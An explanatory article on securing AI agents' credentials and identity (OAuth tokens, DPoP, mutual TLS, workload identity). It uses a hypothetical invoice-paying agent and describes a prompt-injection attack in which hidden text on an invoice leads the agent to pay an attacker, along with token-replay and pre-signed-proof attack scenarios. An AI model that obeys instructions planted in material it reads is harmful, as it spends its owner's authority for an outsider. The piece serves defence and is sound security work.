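# Protecting an AI agent's identity: DPoP tokens, trusted execution environment attestation and semantic policy checks

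## What an AI agent's identity is and how it can be attacked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It might send an email, edit a customer record or pay a bill. The service that receives the agent's request uses credentials to decide whether to act on it. Credentials are data that a program presents to show who it is or what it may do. In practice, an agent's identity is whatever a service can establish about it from its credentials.

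An attacker can steal those credentials, alter the software that holds them, or mislead the agent while every credential stays valid. Engineers have proposed a separate protection against each attack. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties a credential to a secret key. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps code and data isolated from the rest of the machine, and its remote attestation shows a distant party what code is running. A semantic policy check compares each action, before it runs, with what the agent's owner asked for and allowed.

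Only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, according to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, fixed strings that work like passwords for programs, and the rest lend them human employees' credentials.

### An agent that pays invoices

In this example, the owner of a small company sets up an agent to pay suppliers. The agent runs on a rented cloud server. It reads the invoices in the company's mailbox, picks out the supplier, amount and account number, and orders each payment through the bank's web interface. The owner limits each payment to €5,000.

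The crudest way to let the agent into the bank is to give it the owner's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, and the owner can't limit how long the access lasts or what it covers. The owner can shut out one program only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. An attacker who breaks into any program that has the password can reach everything the password protects.

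OAuth 2.0, the standard that Hardt edited for the Internet Engineering Task Force, replaces the password with an access token: a string that stands for a particular scope of access and a particular lifetime. Four parties take part. The resource owner is the person who can grant access, here the company's owner. The client is the program that wants access, here the agent. The authorization server issues tokens, and the resource server holds whatever the client is after. In the example the bank runs both servers, and the resource server is its payments interface. The exchange goes like this:

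1. The agent asks the owner for authorization, usually by sending the owner to the bank's authorization server.
2. The owner logs in there and approves, and the agent receives a grant, commonly in the form of a code.
3. The agent presents the grant to the authorization server and authenticates itself.
4. The authorization server checks the agent and the grant, and issues an access token.
5. The agent sends the token to the payments interface along with a payment request.
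6. The payments interface checks the token and, if it is valid, makes the payment.

The agent never receives the owner's password. Along with an access token, the authorization server may issue a refresh token, which the client can later exchange for new access tokens of the same or narrower scope. An agent that works for weeks on one approval needs a refresh token because the owner will not be there to log in every hour. The agent's machine may therefore hold a credential that lasts longer than the access token.

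The harm a token can do depends on how narrowly the bank restricts it. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, advise authorization servers to restrict each token to one resource server where possible, and to particular actions there. The resource server then has to check those restrictions on every request. If the invoice agent's token were restricted this way, it could be used to order payments of up to €5,000 at this bank, but not to close the account or read the owner's mortgage file.

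### Bearer tokens, signatures and JSON Web Tokens

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Most of the trouble with token theft comes from this rule. The agent sends the token in a header of its web request, such as `Authorization: Bearer mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM`, and the resource server checks only whether the token is valid.

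Jones and Hardt knew the risk and required the connection to be encrypted. But encryption in transit doesn't protect a token at either end, where it is stored in memory, in configuration files and sometimes in logs. They advise against putting tokens in web addresses because servers often log the addresses they receive. A short lifetime also reduces the risk, and the sample token in their standard lasts one hour.

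Digital signatures solve a different problem, forgery. A program generates a pair of mathematically related keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. It computes a signature from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed even a single digit of the message since.

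Authorization servers often issue access tokens as signed documents in a format called the JSON Web Token, or JWT. Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, define it as a set of claims, where a claim is a piece of information about a subject, written as a name and a value. A signed JWT has three parts with full stops between them: a header that names the signing algorithm, the claims, and the signature. The claims in the invoice agent's token might read:

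```
{
  "iss": "bank-authorization-server",
  "sub": "company-owner",
  "act": {"sub": "invoice-agent"},
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "max_payment_eur": 5000,
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

Here `iss` identifies the issuer and `sub` the person whose authority the token carries. The `aud` field identifies the intended recipient, and any other service that follows the standard must reject the token. The `exp` field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, in this case noon UTC on 5 December 2026. The `act` field identifies the agent that acts for the owner. The spending limit is a private claim, a field whose name and meaning the issuer and recipient have agreed on. Anyone who obtains the token can read all these fields, because the encoding of a signed JWT does not conceal them.

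The authorization server signs the token. If a thief changes 5000 to 50000, the signature no longer matches and the payments interface refuses the request. If the thief copies the token without changing it, every check passes, because the signature only shows who issued the token, not who is presenting it. The JWT standard offers a unique identifier, `jti`, which a recipient can use to refuse a token it has already seen. This works for single-use tokens, but an agent needs to use its access token many times within the hour it is valid, so a bank that refused repeat uses would also block the agent.

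### Four meanings of an agent's identity

An access token identifies only one aspect of an agent. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of non-human identity because, they argue, confusing them leads to solutions that do not fit the problem.

A model's identity consists of its weights (the numbers that training produced), its architecture and the record of how its developer trained it. Every company that deploys the same weights has the same model in this sense. Developers publish model cards that describe a model's training data and intended use, but a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the running model is the one it describes.

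A configured agent is a model plus what makes it a particular agent, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that set its role and limits), the tools it may call and the credentials it has received. In the example, this configuration turns a general-purpose language model into an agent that pays this company's suppliers. All of it can change while the model stays the same, and Otsuka and colleagues locate most identity-related vulnerabilities at this level.

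Workload identity belongs to a single running process on one host, under one cloud account. The same configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. When a process requests an identity, a workload identity system checks its properties, such as which software image it started from, and then issues it a short-lived certificate.

Delegated authority is what someone has authorized the agent to do on their behalf, and an OAuth access token carries it. Otsuka and colleagues note that it isn't quite the same kind of thing as the rest, since a model, a configured agent or a process can each carry a delegated grant. When one agent passes part of a job to another, the authority should shrink at each handoff.

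With ordinary OAuth, the bank sees little beyond the delegated authority. If the company's IT contractor replaces the model with a cheaper one or rewrites the system prompt, the token stays valid and the bank notices nothing. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content", and they say the same of tokens, certificates and every other mechanism now in use. The bank also cannot recognise the agent by its habits, as it might a customer, because the same model can produce different actions from the same input.

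### Where the tools come in

The invoice agent also needs access to the mailbox and the bank. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The application that runs the agent contains MCP clients, and each client connects to an MCP server that offers a set of tools. One server might offer "search messages" and "open attachment", and another might offer "create payment".

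An MCP deployment involves more parties than a simple OAuth setup. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes a typical deployment as a user, a host application, one or more clients, servers and authorization servers, and the databases and services behind them. Each extra party is another place where a credential may be stored or leak.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had loose rules on credentials, and they are still changing. In a draft of the specification that preceded the July 2026 release, authorization was optional, and programs with a local connection were to take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings on the machine. Otsuka and colleagues object that once an agent has authenticated to an MCP server, it can use every tool there without a check for each one. If the company's bookkeeper put the mailbox and payment tools on one server,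 an agent given access to the mailbox tools could also use the payment tools.

In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) warns that older servers may not have kept up with the revisions. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, the protocol's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), list agent identity and enterprise-ready security among five priority areas for coming releases.

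### Stealing the token

Suppose the agent's server writes its web requests, including the token, to a log file, and a thief gets the file. The thief copies the token to a laptop in another country and orders a payment of €4,900 to their own account. The payments interface makes the payment because the token is genuine and still within its one-hour lifetime, and the amount is under the token's limit. That limit caps the size of each payment but not the number of payments, so the thief can keep sending them until the token expires or the bank notices a pattern.

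Attackers can also get tokens from places other than logs. Lodderstedt and colleagues' attacker model includes someone who has broken into a resource server and collects the tokens that arrive there. It also includes someone who receives tokens because a misconfigured client sends them to the wrong server, or because a user was tricked into connecting to a server the attacker runs. An agent that connects to many tool servers, some of them written by strangers, gives attackers more of these chances than a program that connects only to one bank.

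They recommend sender-constrained tokens as the remedy, which work only for a sender who proves knowledge of a particular secret. DPoP is one of the two methods they name. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) finalised guidelines in September on keeping attackers from obtaining tokens.

### Altering or cloning the software

An intruder who gains control of the cloud server can misuse the token without taking it off the server. They can edit the agent's program to swap the account number just before each payment goes out. The request still comes from the usual machine with the usual token, and the altered program has access to the key, so it can provide any proof of key possession the bank may ask for. A dishonest employee of the hosting company could do the same, as could someone who slipped a malicious change into a software package the agent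 relies on.

Cloning is a variant in which the intruder copies the whole installation, including credentials and keys, and runs it elsewhere. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone can copy a software image, a saved model or an API key indefinitely, and that the copies are cryptographically identical. They conclude that ensuring that only one copy of an agent runs requires binding it to hardware. In remote attestation, the processor signs a report containing a measurement, a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the code and settings loaded into its protected area. The bank or the authorization server checks this report before it trusts the program.

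### Misleading the agent

An attacker can also exploit an agent without stealing its token or altering its software. Suppose the attacker emails an invoice with a note in small grey type under the total. In the note, the attacker tells automated payment systems that the supplier's bank details have changed, that the owner has already approved the change, and that they should pay €4,800 to the new account at once. The agent reads the note and makes the payment.

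This is prompt injection, in which text placed in material an agent reads causes it to follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives both the owner's instructions and the invoice's content as text, and has no dependable way to tell which text carries the owner's authority. The attacker doesn't always need to include an instruction. Plausible invoices with false account numbers have fooled many human bookkeepers, and they may fool an agent in the same way.

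Security engineers have long called an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program with real authority that an outsider tricks into using that authority on the outsider's behalf. The attacker who wrote the invoice cannot order payments from the company's account, so they target the agent, which can. Prompt injection is one way to trick the agent, and OAuth offers little protection against it. As Otsuka and colleagues observe, OAuth's role ends once the resource server has confirmed that the token is valid and carries the right scope.

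Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, call the new version "confused deputy 2.0" because the attack works through meaning and breaks no access control. They describe the wider threat as "the valid request made for an invalid reason", which also covers cases with no attacker. If the company drops a supplier and nobody tells the agent, the agent may keep paying that supplier's invoices with a valid token. Bucci and colleagues argue that establishing who is acting is necessary but doesn't settle whether they should still be acting. A semantic policy check addresses that second question by testing, at the moment of payment, whether the supplier, account and amount fit what the owner asked the agent to do.

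An attacker can combine these methods. For example, they might steal a token by manipulating the agent's judgement, using a malicious invoice to trick it into emailing the token to a stranger. The table covers each threat separately.

| Threat | In the invoice example | Protection aimed at it | What the protection leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token theft | A thief copies the token and orders payments from another computer | DPoP, which ties the token to a private key | An intruder who can copy or use the key as well; a misled agent, which signs its own harmful requests |
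| Altered or cloned software | An intruder changes the payment code, or runs a copy of the agent elsewhere | TEE attestation, which shows what code is running | Unaltered code that obeys a malicious invoice; weaknesses in the hardware itself |
| Misled agent | A malicious invoice sends a payment to the attacker's account | A semantic policy check before each payment | Harmful payments that the check misjudges; a thief who takes the token straight to the bank and never meets the check |

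## How DPoP ties a token to a key

A thief who copies the invoice agent's access token can order payments because the bank checks only the token. With DPoP, the bank also checks that whoever sends the token holds the agent's private key, which the agent never sends to anyone. The authorization server writes a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token, and the agent uses the private key to sign a short statement, called a DPoP proof, each time it uses the token. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines the method. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 9449 in September 2023.

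Fett and colleagues intend DPoP as extra protection against unforeseen leaks. Their examples include Heartbleed, a bug that exposed the memory of web servers, and a well-known theft of GitHub tokens. They also want to guard against a resource server under an attacker's control, which can take the tokens it receives and try them on other servers. Restricting each token to one recipient, as Lodderstedt and colleagues advise, would prevent this reuse, but Fett and colleagues say many deployments have found it too cumbersome. Connections still have to be encrypted when DPoP is used.

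### From key pair to payment

For the invoice agent, the exchange goes like this:

1. The agent generates a key pair. It chooses the key itself and needs no certificate for it.
2. The agent sends its authorization code to the bank's authorization server, with a DPoP proof in a separate header of the web request.
3. The authorization server checks the proof, computes a SHA-256 hash of the public key and puts the hash into the access token. It marks its response with the token type `DPoP`.
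4. To order a payment, the agent signs a new proof and sends it alongside the token.
5. The payments interface checks the token as before. It then checks the proof and confirms that the key in the proof has the hash that the token names.

The agent's token gains one field:

```
"cnf": {"jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy-DWpqq30jZyJGHTN0d2HglBV3uiguA4I"}
```

The authorization server's signature covers this field along with the rest of the token, so a thief can't swap in the hash of another key. Finding a different key with the same hash is computationally infeasible. Some authorization servers issue opaque tokens, which are strings with no readable content. The resource server then sends the token to the authorization server and receives the hash in the reply.

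An authorization server may ignore the proof and return an ordinary bearer token. The agent can tell this from the token type, and Fett and colleagues require it to discard the response if the agent's security depends on DPoP.

Whether the authorization server ties a refresh token to the DPoP key depends on the client. The invoice agent authenticates itself to the server, so its refresh token already works only for that agent, and the server does not tie it to the key. A phone app typically has no credentials of its own. For such an app, the server must tie the refresh token to the key, and the app must sign with that key at every renewal.

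A thief may also steal the authorization code, for example from a log, and try to redeem it with their own key. The resulting token would carry the hash of the thief's key. The agent can prevent this by including the hash of its own key in an optional parameter, `dpop_jkt`, when it sends the owner to the bank to approve access.

### What a proof contains

A proof is itself a JSON Web Token, but the agent signs it, not the authorization server. The invoice agent's proof for a payment might read as follows, with the long values shortened and the signature left out:

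```
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": {"kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "l8tF...", "y": "9VE4..."}
}
.
{
  "jti": "e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://payments.bank.example/payments",
  "iat": 1796468980,
  "ath": "fUHy...",
  "nonce": "eyJ7..."
}
```

| Field | Content | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `typ` | The fixed value `dpop+jwt` | Passing off a token that the agent signed for some other purpose as a proof |
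| `alg` | The signature algorithm, which must use a public and a private key | Unsigned proofs, and proofs that anyone able to check them could also forge |
| `jwk` | The agent's public key | Use of the token with a thief's key, since its hash will not match the token |
| `jti` | An identifier unique to this proof, for example 96 random bits | A second use of the same proof, if the server keeps a record |
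| `htm` | The method of the web request, such as GET or POST | Use of a proof for reading a balance to order a payment |
| `htu` | The address of the request, without any query after it | Use of the proof at another address |
| `iat` | The time at which the agent made the proof | Use of an old proof |
| `ath` | A SHA-256 hash of the access token | Use of the proof with a different token |
| `nonce` | A recent, unpredictable value from the server | Use of proofs that someone made long in advance |

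Two of these fields are conditional. The agent includes `ath` only when it presents an access token, so the proof in its original token request doesn't include it. The agent includes `nonce` only if the server has supplied one.

The `ath` field matters when one agent works for several people. A bookkeeping firm's agent, for example, might hold tokens for two companies and use the same key for both. Without `ath`, an attacker who captured a proof made for one company's account could attach it to the other company's token. The hash in `ath` limits the proof to one token, so a renewed token needs new proofs.

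### The server's twelve checks

Fett and colleagues list twelve checks that a server has to make before it accepts a proof, in any order it likes. They serve five purposes:

- Three concern form. The request has no more than one DPoP header, the header holds a single well-formed JWT, and the JWT contains every required field.
- Four concern the signature. The type is `dpop+jwt`, the algorithm is one the server accepts, the signature matches the public key in the proof, and the sender has not included the private key by mistake.
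- Two compare the proof with the request, one for the method and one for the address.
- Two concern freshness. The nonce matches if the server issued one, and the time of creation falls within an acceptable window.
- The last concerns the access token. Its hash matches `ath`, and the key it names is the key in the proof.

None of the twelve checks requires the server to remember which proofs it has already seen. The server may store each proof's `jti` and refuse repeats, and Fett and colleagues call strict enforcement "a very strong protection" against replay. But they accept that this isn't always feasible, for instance when several machines answer at one address without sharing memory.

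### A stolen token, with numbers

Suppose the authorization server issues the agent a token at 11:00 that expires at noon. A thief gets the token at 11:10 and orders a payment of €4,900, just under the limit, every ten seconds.

With a bearer token, the thief can make payments for fifty minutes. That is enough time for 300 payments totalling €1,470,000, unless the bank notices or the account runs out of money first.

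If the authorization server has tied the token to the agent's key, the thief needs a proof signed with that key for each request and can't produce one. A proof signed with the thief's own key fails because that key's hash differs from the one in the token. The thief might instead send the token with the word `Bearer` in front of it rather than `DPoP`. A server that supports both types of token must refuse it. A server that predates DPoP would probably ignore the field containing the key's hash and accept the token, so this protection works only if the bank has upgraded the resource server.

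Now suppose the leaked log also contains a proof the agent made at 11:09:40 for a payment. The standard limits how long servers may accept a proof, preferably to seconds or minutes. If the bank allows sixty seconds, the thief can try to use this proof until 11:10:40. They can also change the payee and the amount, because the proof doesn't cover either. Whether the attack works then depends on whether the bank records the `jti`.

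| What the thief has | Time left | Payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bearer token | 50 minutes | 300 | €1,470,000 |
| A DPoP token without a proof | None | 0 | €0 |
| A DPoP token and one proof; the bank keeps no record of `jti` | 40 seconds | 4 | €19,600 |
| The same, but the bank records `jti` and the agent's request arrived first | None | 0 | €0 |
| The same, but the thief blocked the agent's request | 40 seconds | 1 | €4,900 |

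The total is only €19,600 because the thief sends requests slowly. A script that sent ten requests a second would take €1,960,000 in the same forty seconds. A short window therefore does little to protect a payments interface unless the bank also refuses repeats.

### What a proof leaves unprotected

Fett and colleagues acknowledge that the agent signs the method and address of a request but not its body, which contains the payee and the amount. An intruder who controls a machine that decrypts traffic in front of the payments interface could change a €1,200 payment to a supplier into a €4,900 payment to themselves, and the request would still pass all twelve checks. Software along the way often rewrites web requests in harmless ways, which makes it hard for two parties to agree on which bytes a signature covers. Fett and colleagues therefore chose to sign just enough to tie the proof to the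 request and to rely on the encrypted connection for the integrity of the message. Developers can add further fields to a proof. Semantic policy checks address the separate question of whether the payee and amount are the right ones.

An attacker who runs code inside the client can use the key. In a browser, this usually happens through cross-site scripting, where an attacker injects a script into a web page. On the invoice agent's server, the code might come from a malicious software package. Fett and colleagues see no feasible defence at this level other than keeping hostile code out.

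A non-extractable key, held in a hardware or software module that signs on request but never releases it, limits the damage an intruder can do. If the agent's private key is in an ordinary file, an intruder can copy it and sign proofs from anywhere, even after the company has cleaned up the server. If the key is non-extractable, the intruder can obtain new signatures only while they have access to the running agent. They can still use those proofs from another machine. They can also alter the agent's software so that its next token carries the hash of a key they control, in which case the module gives no protection.

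The intruder can also prepare proofs for later use, because the client sets each proof's creation time. Someone who controls the agent for a few seconds at 11:10 could have it sign fifty proofs, one for each minute until noon, and leave with the proofs and the token. At €4,900 each, the proofs are worth €245,000. Recording the `jti` doesn't help, since every proof has a new one. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on an office computer and uses them later on another machine to get around the bank's audit controls. They note that the server can then confirm only that the sender possesses a proof, not who has the key.

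Prepared proofs stop working when the access token expires, because a proof for the next token must include that token's hash, which nobody can compute before the token exists. An intruder who also stole a refresh token might use a prepared proof to obtain a new access token, but would have no proof to use with it. Fett and colleagues therefore advise against long-lived access tokens when the server doesn't use nonces.

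A nonce closes the gap more fully. When the agent sends a request without one, the payments interface rejects it with the error `use_dpop_nonce` and returns an unpredictable value for the agent to include in a new signed proof. The interface can send the next nonce with a successful response, which avoids another extra round trip. Once it has given the agent a nonce, it must reject any proof without one, or an attacker could leave the field out. Proofs that an intruder prepared at 11:10 then fail as soon as the interface stops accepting the nonce from 11:10. The interface can also put its own clock time into the nonce, so it no longer has to rely on the agent's clock.

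Finally, DPoP does not authenticate the client. A valid proof shows that the sender has a certain key, and the authorization server will tie a token to whatever key arrives with an acceptable token request. The key doesn't identify the company that runs the agent, the model it uses or the software around it. The agent has to establish its identity separately, and Fett and colleagues designed DPoP to work with any of the existing methods. They point out that the client's credentials and the proof are not cryptographically linked. The authorization server can tell only that both came through the same encrypted connection.

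### Binding the token to the connection

The main alternative to DPoP is mutual TLS, which works at the level of the encrypted connection. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections, and normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves during connection setup that it holds the matching private key. Under the RFC 8705 standard, the authorization server can put a hash of the client's certificate into the access token. The agent must then use the same certificate whenever it connects to the payments interface.

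Mutual TLS protects against replay better than DPoP does. *Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID FAPI 2.0* (Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele, 2024) points out that a thief who copies an entire earlier request still can't open a connection in the client's name. There is no separate proof to steal. TLS also protects the whole message in transit, including the payee and the amount.

Fett and colleagues developed DPoP for programs that can't easily use mutual TLS, especially browser applications, where choosing certificates is awkward for users. The invoice agent runs on a server and doesn't have this problem, so mutual TLS is a serious option for agents like it if the bank offers it.

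Token Binding was an earlier attempt to get the same benefit in browsers by tying tokens and authorization codes to TLS connections. It needed browser support, which did not come, and the OAuth version never got beyond a draft. *An Extensive Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID Financial-grade API* (Fett, Hosseyni and Küsters, 2019) lists it among the mechanisms of FAPI 1.0, a strict version of OAuth for banking. FAPI 2.0 dropped Token Binding and lets clients choose between DPoP and mutual TLS.

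### What the formal analysis of FAPI 2.0 proved

Researchers have examined DPoP most rigorously as part of FAPI 2.0, a standard developed by the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body. The foundation commissioned the University of Stuttgart to analyze FAPI 2.0 while it was still being written. According to the foundation's *FAPI 2.0* announcement, no earlier web login or authorization standard had been accompanied by such an analysis from the beginning.

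Hosseyni and colleagues used a mathematical model of the web that includes browsers, servers, scripts and redirects. In models of this kind messages are symbolic expressions and the cryptography is perfect. One rule, for example, is that decrypting with the private key *y* recovers a message *x* encrypted with the matching public key:

dec(enc(*x*, pub(*y*)), *y*) = *x*

The attacker records every message they receive and can send anything the model's rules let them derive from those messages. A proof in the model therefore excludes every attack those rules allow, including attacks nobody has thought of. It doesn't cover weak ciphers or programming errors.

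The working group behind FAPI 2.0 asked for security against an attacker who controls the network and can send links to users. The attacker can also read authorization requests and responses, direct a client's token requests to the wrong server, read the client's requests to resource servers, and read and alter the replies. Under these conditions, the group wanted nobody to be able to access an honest user's data, log in as that user, or trick a user into working in the attacker's account.

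The first version did not meet these goals. Two of the assumptions contradicted the goals, because an attacker who can read a resource server's reply already has the user's data. The researchers also found six attacks on the core protocol, which they describe across the 2024 paper and a longer version, *Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID FAPI 2.0 Family of Protocols*, by Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele.

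| Attack | What the attacker does | How the working group responded |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker token injection | Feeds their own token to a misconfigured client, so that a user works in the attacker's account | Clients must take server addresses from the authorization server's published data |
| Client impersonation | Collects a client's login statements through a wrong address and obtains a token for the attacker's own key | The same change |
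| DPoP proof replay | Resends a leaked request and its proof over a new connection | It narrowed the assumption about leaks and described optional countermeasures |
| Browser swapping | Gets a user to approve access in a session that the attacker started | It found no workable fix and stopped assuming that authorization responses leak |
| Cuckoo's token | Returns a stolen token to the client it belongs to, which then uses it on the attacker's behalf | It described an optional countermeasure |
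| Authorization request leak | Takes over a user's half-finished login and completes it with the attacker's account | It described optional measures that make the attack harder |

The replay attack is the weakness in the worked example above. Neither DPoP nor FAPI 2.0 required servers to accept each proof only once. The researchers also found a variant in which the attacker blocks the client's original request, so the stolen copy arrives first and a record of used proofs doesn't catch it. The working group explained that its assumption about leaked proofs referred to server logs, which leak after the server has handled a request. It reworded the assumption, which ruled out the variant. To stop ordinary replay, the researchers proposed mandatory nonces that the resource server accepts only once. The group listed this as one of several options and left the choice to implementers.

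DPoP does not authenticate the client, so an attacker who impersonates a client can meet all of DPoP's requirements with a valid key and valid proofs. The authorization server then ties the token to the attacker's key.

In the cuckoo's token attack, a thief has a stolen token but can't use it directly because it is tied to an honest client's key. The thief signs up as a user of that client and chooses an authorization server that the thief controls. When the client requests a token from this server, the server returns the stolen one. The client then signs a proof with its own key, fetches the victim's data and shows it to the thief. The working group judged that the conditions for this attack "do not apply to many ecosystems". They could well apply to an agent service that works for many companies and lets customers connect servers they choose.

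With the fixes in place, Hosseyni and colleagues proved that all the security goals hold for any number of users, clients, servers and simultaneous sessions. The final theorem assumes an attacker who controls the network, reads authorization requests, and reads requests to resource servers after the servers have answered them. It requires resource servers to use single-use nonces with DPoP, and clients to check that a token came from the authorization server responsible for the data they request. The guarantee that nobody can trick a user into logging in to the attacker's account applies only if the authorization request did not leak. The model leaves out refresh tokens, and the researchers wrote the proofs by hand, without checking them by computer.

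The final standard, the OpenID Foundation's *fapi-security-profile-2* (2025), describes the profile as "proved by formal analysis to meet the stated attacker model". That overstates the protection at a bank that skips the optional countermeasures, because the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the data is safe if the attacker controls the client that holds the key. It therefore covers theft of the invoice agent's token, but not an intruder who rewrites the agent's program.

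The longer version of the analysis also covers an add-on called Message Signing, which lets a client sign whole web requests. The bank could then detect a change to the payee or amount, even one an intruder made after decryption. It could also prove later that the agent had sent the order. The researchers proved that this second property holds too, so Message Signing is an analysed option for anyone who needs the body of a request signed.

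### Agents that do not use HTTP

DPoP assumes that the agent makes its requests over HTTP. The proof travels in an HTTP header, its `htm` and `htu` fields give the request's HTTP method and address, and the server sends its nonce in an HTTP response. Some agents also place messages in queues such as Kafka, call other programs through gRPC, or talk to an MCP server on the same machine. These channels may have no method, web address or place for a separate proof header.

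In May 2026 Ashwin Ambekar, an engineer at eBay, proposed a replacement for DPoP called Enveloped Proof of Possession, or EPOP. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026), last revised in July, is one person's draft and not a standard. In EPOP the agent puts the access token inside the proof and signs them together. A general field called `rctx` replaces the HTTP method and address and can name any kind of destination and action. Servers must record each `jti` and refuse repeats, which is stricter than DPoP.

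Ambekar's other argument for a single object is that proxies and gateways often remove headers they don't recognise. He writes that if one of them drops the DPoP header, the protection silently disappears for the whole chain. This overstates the danger, because a server that follows the DPoP standard must refuse a key-bound token that arrives without a proof. Payments would more likely fail visibly, which is still a practical nuisance. The envelope makes requests with JWT access tokens 6 to 14% larger than under DPoP, and requests with opaque tokens slightly smaller.

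EPOP also does away with the round trip for a nonce. The client computes its own value, the `cnonce`, from the current time, the proof's identifier and a key derived from public information:

```
T      = floor(current time / step)
key    = HKDF-SHA256(seed || public key, SHA256(public key), "epop-cnonce-v1", 32)
cnonce = HMAC-SHA256(key, jti || T)
```

HKDF and HMAC are standard ways of deriving keys and codes from other data, and the double bar joins two values end to end. The server repeats the calculation for the current time step and the steps just before and after it. With thirty-second steps, a proof works for at most a minute and a half.

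On the OAuth mailing list, DeCock (2026) objected that a `cnonce` can't replace a DPoP nonce, which stops proofs prepared in advance because nobody can predict it. Anyone can compute at 11:10 the `cnonce` for 11:30. Ambekar (2026) replied with his reasons for the envelope and figures on its size, but did not answer this objection. The July draft partly addresses it with a seed, a value that each server publishes and is supposed to change from time to time. Changing the seed invalidates proofs prepared under the old one. But the seed is optional and the draft sets no schedule for changing it, so an intruder could still prepare proofs for use before the next change.

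Neil Madden, another participant, thought DPoP is safer because it is specific to HTTP. He argued that a design for every channel makes crucial checks conditional. He also disliked having to open an envelope from an unknown sender to find the token that shows whether to trust it. Ambekar (2026), in *New Draft*, answered that DPoP has conditional parts too, such as the nonce, and that TLS client certificates also involve checking a signature before deciding whether to trust the key. His second answer is fair, but Madden is right about the conditions. Every DPoP proof must include the request's HTTP method and address, whereas `rctx` is optional in the July draft. If a client omits `rctx`, a dishonest server could pass the envelope on to another server that accepts the same token. The second server keeps its own record of used identifiers, which would not show that the envelope had already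 been used.

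## The case for managing agents with existing identity standards

DPoP shows that a sender holds a certain key, but the bank still has to find out whose key it is. Many engineers who write identity standards think the industry solved this problem years ago for ordinary software. Large companies run thousands of small programs that call one another with nobody there to type a password. Under existing standards, each of these running programs, called a workload, gets an identity, a key and a short-lived credential. These engineers see an AI agent as another workload that needs no new kind of identity.

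Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work at AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies, set out this view most fully in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. They define an agent as a workload that goes back and forth between a language model and a set of tools until the model or the agent's logic ends the job. The model's output determines the next step, but the program around the model makes the request. The bank therefore deals only with the program, and the program needs the credential.

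In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo says the draft grew out of frustration that each new proposal for agent identity started from first principles and reinvented token formats companies already used at enormous scale. He calls the problem an "assembly gap" rather than a "standards gap." He accepts that agents are riskier than most workloads because they choose their tools while running, cross company boundaries within a single task, and may start and stop within seconds. He sees these as reasons to use short-lived credentials tied to a key, and most of the standards for those already exist.

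The third revision of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues appeared on 6 July 2026. The Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has since adopted the draft, and by early September the group's version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced the earlier text. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, but it is still not a standard.

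### An identity based on observed facts

A program that needs a password to fetch its other passwords has to keep the first one somewhere. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a set of open standards for workload identity, avoids this by relying on what a process is and where it runs. With SPIRE, the reference implementation, the invoice agent would get its identity like this:

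1. The company's IT contractor registers a rule. A process that runs from the approved software image, under a particular user account, gets the identifier `spiffe://company.example/invoice-agent`.
2. A SPIRE helper program on the cloud server proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for instance with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
3. The invoice agent starts and asks the helper for an identity over a local connection. It presents no secret.
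4. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end, and looks up its user account and software image.
5. If these facts match the rule, the SPIRE server signs a certificate that ties the identifier to a new key pair. The helper passes the certificate and the private key to the agent.
6. The helper renews the certificate before it expires. The default lifetime is one hour.

The agent can then authenticate to the bank's authorization server with this certificate instead of the fixed secret that many programs still send. The bank must decide in advance to trust certificates from the company's SPIRE server. The bank also relies on the helper's observations, which an intruder who controls the operating system can falsify. Hardware attestation is meant to address this risk.

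Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have exactly one identifier of this type and a credential that cryptographically ties it to the agent. They call static API keys an antipattern because a key works for anyone who has it, carries no identity and usually lasts a long time. They also forbid giving the language model access to any credential. This prevents a malicious invoice from tricking the model into emailing the token to a stranger, but the program will still use the token for whatever payment the model chooses.

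An agent can prove possession of its key through mutual TLS or either of two WIMSE methods. With the Workload Proof Token, the agent signs a short statement, similar to a DPoP proof, that contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the agent's identity credential. With HTTP Message Signatures, the agent signs parts of the request, including a digest of the body, which an ordinary DPoP proof omits.

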